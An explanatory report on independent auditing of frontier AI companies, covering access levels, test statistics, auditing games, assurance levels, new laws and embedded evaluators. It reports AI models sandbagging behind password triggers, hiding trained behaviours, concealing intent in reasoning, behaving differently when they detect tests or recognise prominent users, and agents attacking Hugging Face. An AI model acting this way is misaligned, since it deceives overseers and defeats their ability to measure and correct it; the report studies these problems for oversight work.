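An auditor with black-box access can only give a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations (the values it computes as it processes text) and train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, code and the company's own test results. Interviews with staff also fall into this category.

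| Access | What the auditor can do | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions, try to get around safeguards | Failures that the right question can trigger | The auditor has to think of the question |
| White-box | Read activations, search for weak points by computer, retrain the model | Abilities and knowledge that a model does not show in its answers | Results are hard to interpret; greater risk of leaks |
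| Documents and staff | Read records, question employees, repeat the company's tests | How the company trained the model and makes decisions | The company may leave things out or be mistaken |

Black-box testing has the advantage that the auditor tests the system itself, not a description of it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this as the main reason for treating black-box access as the minimum for any audit, and also notes that the method works on any kind of model. Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful but point out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A black-box tester also can't tell whether a model is harmless or a filter is blocking its harmful answers. An auditor with white-box access can remove the filter, or briefly train the model on a forbidden task to see whether it still has the ability.

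Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak trade secrets or model weights. One solution is an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy it. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as outside reviewers do in other industries with sensitive information.

Evaluators need enough time as well as access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The EU's Code of Practice provides for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. The paper suggests three levels of access: black-box with little information for minor updates, grey-box with substantial information for large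 improvements, and white-box with comprehensive information for the biggest jumps in capability.

Documents and staff can reveal things that tests of a model would probably miss. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them, which would mislead anyone monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

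Anthropic's first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, and a follow-up question was enough to expose it. Deliberate deception would have been much harder to catch. METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

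Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given nothing.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor runs 300 tests on a model and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, it passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes 300 independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

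(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean tests (3/300 = 1%). The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests can't show that. If people use the model ten million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 100,000 failures a day.

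| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day this allows, at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

Whether such a bound is good enough depends on how harmful the failure is. A company might tolerate 100,000 clumsy answers a day, but a single set of working instructions for a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe. Few auditors could run 30 million tests and check every answer, and even that would not rule out one failure a day.

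The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and made ten slightly different versions of each, the model may pass or fail all ten versions of a scenario together. The auditor then has closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and the upper bound rises to about 10%.

A more serious assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The bound applies only to the kinds of request from which the auditor drew the tests. If one request in a thousand involves a situation the auditor never thought of, then at ten million uses a day the model could fail 10,000 times a day and still have passed all 300 tests. Real users are also hard to imitate. UK AISI studied whether models disclose their identity and found that people's questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones. In ambiguous situations, only 31% of people asked about identity directly.

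Auditors can search deliberately for dangerous failures instead of sampling at random, which works better for rare, severe harms. But the results provide little evidence of how often failures happen in real use. Anthropic gave this warning about its own estimates from such a search, because it had chosen and adjusted the scenarios to find interesting failures. A search can prove that a danger exists by finding one dangerous answer, but it can't rule the danger out by finding none.

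### When the model can tell who is asking

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and if it then behaves better than it would in real use, it will look safer than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that during a test in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the evaluators, "I think you're testing me", and asked them to be honest about what they were doing.

METR raised this problem in both of its reviews of Anthropic's work on sabotage. In the first, it argued that a model might learn to recognise tests without saying so in its written reasoning. In the second, a March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR's main disagreement was that, because of this problem, the tests for harmful aims might be less sensitive than Anthropic thought (METR, 2026). *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes a white-box check, in which auditors train a simple program to read the model's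 activations and guess whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the program guesses better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests, which is a useful warning but does not prove that the model acts on it.

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published *User awareness in frontier models*, which gives evidence that models also react to the user's identity. The researchers created 280 user profiles in four equal groups: well-known AI researchers, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally shows the model the user's email address, so they put each profile's details there and in the tool's memory files. They gave the Claude models the same tasks under each identity. These included predicting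 their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimating whether they could solve a hard problem, grading an answer, and responding to a request that might be harmful.

The average differences were small but very unlikely to be chance. Compared with ordinary users, the well-known AI researchers got these results:

| What the researchers measured | Average change |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence that it would act as it had said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
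| Model's estimate of its chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 points lower |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | 0.11 lower |
| How often the model reasoned before responding to a borderline request | 10 points higher |

Some individuals produced much larger changes. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model was 5 points less confident in its predictions of its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the name and the employer seem to matter. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported less confidence about their own behaviour to Askell than to an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

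Zhong and colleagues did not find that the models were hiding anything dangerous, and the models refused well-known AI researchers outright about as often as they refused ordinary users. Much of the study also measures models' predictions about themselves rather than their actual behavior. Even so, the finding is awkward for auditors, who are often well-known AI safety researchers working from identifiable accounts. An auditor can at least use an ordinary name and email address, and repeat some tests under several identities.

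It is harder to notice that a model is doing this. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt doubts this is enough, because reviewing random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen.

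### Searching for a planted flaw

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a real model, nobody knows whether the model is safe or the auditor missed something. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it.

In an early experiment of this kind in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers, then gave it to four teams to audit. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which had only black-box access and no training data, did not. METR was not very reassured by the successes, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It wanted to know whether auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

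Later that year, a harder game tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) formed two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models. Some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The rest were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to confuse the auditors. The other team had 160 hours of work to decide which models were sandbagging.

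The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts did not work, because the red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model convincingly. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the double negatives.

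The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This helped them find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. Some of the honest models also improved, so a jump in scores did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is, because the auditor can measure its full performance after training without deciding why it improved.

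Taylor and colleagues caution that they studied few models and only one team of auditors. They also deliberately trained the models to sandbag, as a dishonest developer might. A model that had learned to sandbag on its own could be easier to catch, for example because it reasons about sandbagging in writing, or harder to catch, because it resists the auditors' training.

AI systems can do the searching too, which allows far more trials. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

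With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. Its best result, 58.0%, came from another black-box method, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. White-box tools did less well overall, although they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models. One white-box method, which alters a model's activations to push it towards honesty, lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

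Models in which the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, and the best tool's advantage mostly disappeared on the hardest models. An auditor of a real model does not know which group it resembles. The agent also often failed to make good use of the evidence from its tools, because it used a tool too little or could not tell a real clue from noise, though a stronger agent would probably do better.

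The experiments only partly support the case for white-box access. Retraining a model was very valuable in the sandbagging game, but reading activations gave mixed results in both experiments. Auditors need the deeper access partly so that the tools can improve, though granting it today does not guarantee that they will find a hidden flaw.

### Reaching a conclusion and stating its confidence

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows how an auditor reaches a conclusion from imperfect evidence. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same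 answer as one who thought it was zero.

Five people at first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR (2026), one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had wrongly counted this as a no. METR concluded that the report's evidence did not establish that the risk was very low.

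METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This is reasonable, but an auditor who has to decide before release would not have the evidence from public use. METR began the review on 6 March 2026, after the model went on sale, and finished on 27 April.

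Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditor has checked the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion but not necessarily a safer company, because the conclusion could be that the company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the auditor sees | A claim it can support | What it can miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
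|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its reasoning, and some internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training records, and interviews across the company, for months | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
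| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model, all relevant staff and records, and continuous monitoring, over years | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, surprise inspections, and several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

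They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that. Even the highest figure is small next to the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle one copyright case, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers.

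AAL-1 is clearly attainable now. METR's assessment of four developers had some features of AAL-2, including its company-wide scope, but METR said it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best, and AAL-4 as infeasible, with the methods available in January 2026. The dates for those two levels depended on large investments starting soon.

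The level of an audit matters for a pause as well as for its alternatives, because anyone checking that a company has stopped or slowed its training must be able to rule out a hidden training run. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 cannot do that. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should verify a slowdown, which Krywko describes as the field's most prominent responsibility yet. To verify one properly, auditors would need something close to AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might require AAL-4.

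### Reporting and repeating

An audit report should state the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication but not change the conclusions.

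Much of an audit's benefit may come before the auditor publishes its findings. A draft of METR's 2025 review listed 23 problems with Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic revised the report in response, and the published review lists 12.

An audit's conclusions also go out of date quickly. METR's 2026 review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but excludes Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to review slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the system for changes. After an important change, the certification would lapse until an auditor had looked again. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should make a certification lapse.

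### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

An audit of a whole AI company needs people who understand machine learning, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance, among other things. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. AI companies compete for many of the same people. A large proportion of the experts also own stock in AI companies, which makes them poor candidates to lead an audit of one.

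Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to find more auditors. Specialist firms could work together under one lead auditor, and academics could train for part-time audit work. Accreditation would show which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues also want some legal protection for auditors acting in good faith, since a small firm might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one unwelcome finding could lead to a ruinous lawsuit. Demand for auditors will rise before most of these measures can have much effect, because an Illinois law requiring yearly audits takes effect in 2027.

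One early standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations on matters such as access and conflicts of interest. It does not specify how safe a model has to be or how much testing is enough. Two competent auditors could therefore apply different criteria to the same company and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider would have no agreed way to decide between them.

A detailed standard would make audits easier to compare, but it could be out of date within months, and companies might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues would keep the general aims fixed and let the methods change. They want an independent body to inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from auditors who do it badly, modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Such a body would need legislation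 to have real power.

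## Who audits, who pays and who may publish

The public can learn very little from even a thorough audit if the company chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor sees and edits the report. In the United States in 2026, most outside assessment of frontier developers happened on terms the developers had accepted voluntarily. Anthropic let six METR staff work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to that of its own employees. OpenAI agreed to a narrower arrangement with four outside groups, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by 31 December. Illinois passed a law requiring yearly audits from 2027. In December, a California legislator proposed that the state assign evaluators to developers.

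| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1 (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | No | No | No | Yes, every year | Yes, for large developers |
| Who picks and pays | Anthropic picks; no fee | OpenAI picks and approves each person; no fee | Each company hires its own auditor | The developer must arrange the audit | The state assigns evaluators |
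| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and selected tests | Broad requirements only | Set by the law | Inside the company |
| What happens to the findings | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Transluce publishes on released models; OpenAI can redact | A board committee reviews compliance | Publication under the law's rules | The state could order a company to contain or disclose an incident |

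### Promises and laws

The White House accord dates from the end of September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) met President Trump. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, and to bring in independent auditors. An independent committee of each company's board would review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce it. A bill for mandatory safety reviews stalled in the Senate the same week, on 29 September.

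Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the accord's first deadline is 31 December. By then, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the board committee should also aim to have met. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract in December, whatever the scope of the work. It is also odd that companies must hire auditors a month before the standards they would presumably check are due.

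Illinois's SB 315 is much firmer. It requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bill's wording. The auditor can check a developer against the safety framework that the law requires the developer to publish, even if that framework is weak. Transparency Coalition also lists no duty to stop work on a model after a bad result.

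California regulates auditors but does not yet require developers to use them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the state's term for outside auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

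METR will have to join the register if its work inside Anthropic now counts as an AI audit under California law. If the work doesn't count, the best-known outside check on a frontier developer could fall outside the state's standards. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. Illinois has created demand for audits, and California and Virginia are working on the supply of qualified auditors, but none of the three has yet done both.

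On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. The bill, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, rather than the 15 days allowed under SB 53, and within one hour if lives were in imminent danger.

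AB 1 also defines a large developer differently from SB 53. SB 53 sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, while AB 1 sets it at $100 million in spending on frontier AI research and development. A company that spends $2 billion a year on research but has nothing to sell would escape SB 53's heaviest duties but not AB 1's. AB 1's threshold fits the risk better, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

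The bill is still early in the legislative process, and Congress could override it. A bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. If Congress passed it as written, Illinois's audit requirement would probably be at risk too.

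### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that others could verify any slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since carried out these promises quite differently.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

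METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic illustrates what auditors can learn from such access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Someone testing only the public chatbot could not have separated the effect of AI from that of more staff or more chips.

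Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside companies because they have usually tested models just before public release, which is too late. Apollo thinks these tests could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026 supports it, since METR also found the most worrying risks in models used internally.

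OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its pilot. Transluce staff will have six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

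Transluce says the access in OpenAI's pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. The programme appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short but praises OpenAI's choice of partners and notes that nobody forced the company to do it. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. If the accord's other signatories interpret it the same way, they could also consider a few weeks of narrow access sufficient.

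The pilot is still a large improvement on a short test before release. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use models internally, and whether it would be visible in the model's reasoning.

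Narrow access can also produce useful findings. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had discovered several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March had also revealed weaknesses. Short visits are suited to finding weaknesses in a single system, but not to ruling out a hidden training run.

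### Who pays

METR does not take payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

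Anthropic pays Accenture, however. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better when it announced the arrangement. Accenture also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell AI services to businesses, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm can survive losing one partner, but the staff who run the partnership may care a great deal about keeping it.

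Refusing fees does not make an evaluator fully independent, because it also benefits from access. METR's research and reputation rest partly on seeing things that other researchers can't, and METR knows that Anthropic could end the arrangement after a harsh report. METR also works with OpenAI and other developers, which gives it some protection if it loses one company's goodwill. A young organisation with a single partner would be in a weaker position.

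### Who may publish

AI companies give two reasons for controlling what evaluators publish. Some information could help people misuse a model, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

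In October, Anthropic announced fairly tight limits on its power over METR's reports. It cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

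Three weeks later, METR published the study from which Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. That study followed a looser rule, which let Anthropic redact *any* non-public information, probably because METR had begun the work in August, before Amodei's pledge. The narrower categories have therefore had little testing, and a category such as model design could be interpreted very broadly.

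METR did have a right to tell readers when redactions mattered. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell which conclusions rest on hidden material. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report a year earlier, METR (2025) saw both the full and the redacted text and judged the redactions justified on balance. That judgment is useful, though readers cannot check it without seeing the full text.

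OpenAI's terms for Transluce are stricter. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI reads it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, receives the unredacted findings. If Transluce found that an internal model deceives its testers, it would report this in full to the committee but could not tell the public.

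Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo goes too far, since a public report should not contain instructions for defeating a company's safeguards. Edwards's point is harder to answer. Anthropic said it made its November redactions because the information could speed up other developers, but withholding such information serves its commercial interests as well as it serves safety. When the two coincide, an outsider cannot tell which one the company acted on, and the company itself may not know. A public authority with no stake in the company could rule on disputed passages,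 but none of the voluntary arrangements provides for this.

### After a bad finding

On 5 November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, which the company had set for the risk that AI would automate its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which shows that the right to publish has some value, but METR had no power to make the company act on it.

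Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges is right that the comparison fails on authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot remove the examiner.

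An assessor that disagrees with OpenAI can go to the company's executives and then to its Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI's assessors see less than METR does at Anthropic, but they have a formal route to people who can delay a release. It is not obvious that this power helps with a model OpenAI never plans to release.

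A published finding can also help a regulator. California's attorney general has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53, so an evaluator's report that a company had skipped a safeguard promised in its safety framework would provide a lead to investigate. The published results of Illinois's audits could do the same. Voluntary evaluation is more useful in a state with a disclosure law than in one without, unless the company has redacted the part of the report that shows a breach.

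AB 1 would create the most direct route from discovery to action by letting California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one. A third-party evaluator working inside the company could be the first outsider to notice such an incident. A worrying trend that had not yet caused an incident would be harder to act on.

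### Friends and colleagues

Chiodo also objects to embedding itself, because auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff come to feel part of the company and find it hard to criticise. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even without a bribe, an evaluator might accept an explanation from a friend that she would have questioned from a stranger, or soften her criticism of someone she will see at lunch.

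METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the rules that apply to accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. AI safety is a small field in which many people have worked, studied or lived together, so rules this strict would exclude a large share of the people who understand the subject.

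Chiodo's demands for access and distance also conflict. He thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and people talk more freely to someone they know. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff like colleagues therefore improves their access but reduces their distance from the company. An auditor who visits for two weeks will keep more distance but will probably learn less, and can be misled more easily.

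Companies and regulators can reduce the problem while still embedding evaluators. Evaluators could move to a different audited company every year or two, and someone who has never worked at the site could review their conclusions before publication. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which in other professions keep people from moving straight between an auditor and its client. A two-year ban on evaluators taking jobs at a company they audited would be especially valuable, because AI companies can offer salaries nonprofits cannot match.

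State assignment would not remove this problem, because AB 1's evaluators would also work beside a developer's staff every day. But the state would assign them, so a company could not dismiss them for conclusions it disliked.

### Evaluator shopping

A company that can choose its auditor can look for one who will reach the conclusion it wants, which is called evaluator shopping. It might approach several auditors and publish only the most favorable result, or learn which firms use easier tests and hire one of them. The company need not be dishonest, because a manager who believes a model is safe will naturally think that the auditor who agrees is the most competent.

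Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and any one auditor has a 70% chance of finding and reporting it. An assigned auditor would miss it 30% of the time. A company that privately consults *n* auditors gets at least one clean report with probability

1 − 0.7ⁿ

The chance that at least one auditor passes the company is 51% with two auditors, 66% with three and 83% with five. The company has turned a probable warning into a probable pass, even though every auditor in the example is honest and equally skilled. In practice, auditors use similar methods and miss the same things, so consulting more of them would help the company somewhat less than in the example. A rule that companies must disclose every audit they commission, including unfinished ones, would remove much of the advantage.

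The White House accord is the most vulnerable to auditor shopping, since each company hires its own auditor and no common standard defines what the auditor must examine. Illinois's requirement has a similar weakness if developers can choose freely among auditors. Transluce's agreement has a milder version of the problem, because OpenAI has to approve each member of the embedded team. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same power to exclude someone it found troublesome.

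Assigning auditors to developers is the most direct way to address developers' shopping for lenient ones. Anthropic proposed assigning evaluators in June 2026, and AB 1 would have California assign them. No public body was able to do so by that autumn, so Anthropic chose METR and Accenture itself. Assignment works only if the assigning body keeps the industry from influencing its choices and has enough good auditors to choose from, and at present there are very few.

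Public ratings would let companies keep choosing their auditors but make lenient auditors easier to recognise. A public body could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, or give auditors models with planted flaws, and publish the results. The auditing experiments of 2025 and 2026 show that this is feasible. They also show that skilled teams can miss most of what they are looking for, so early ratings might be low for every auditor.

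Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and the fund would pay the auditors. The sums are manageable. If the six companies in the White House accord each contributed $5 million a year, the fund would receive $30 million a year, less than half of what METR raised in six months. Auditors would no longer fear losing a client's fee, but companies could still shop for a lenient auditor unless the fund also chose who audits them.

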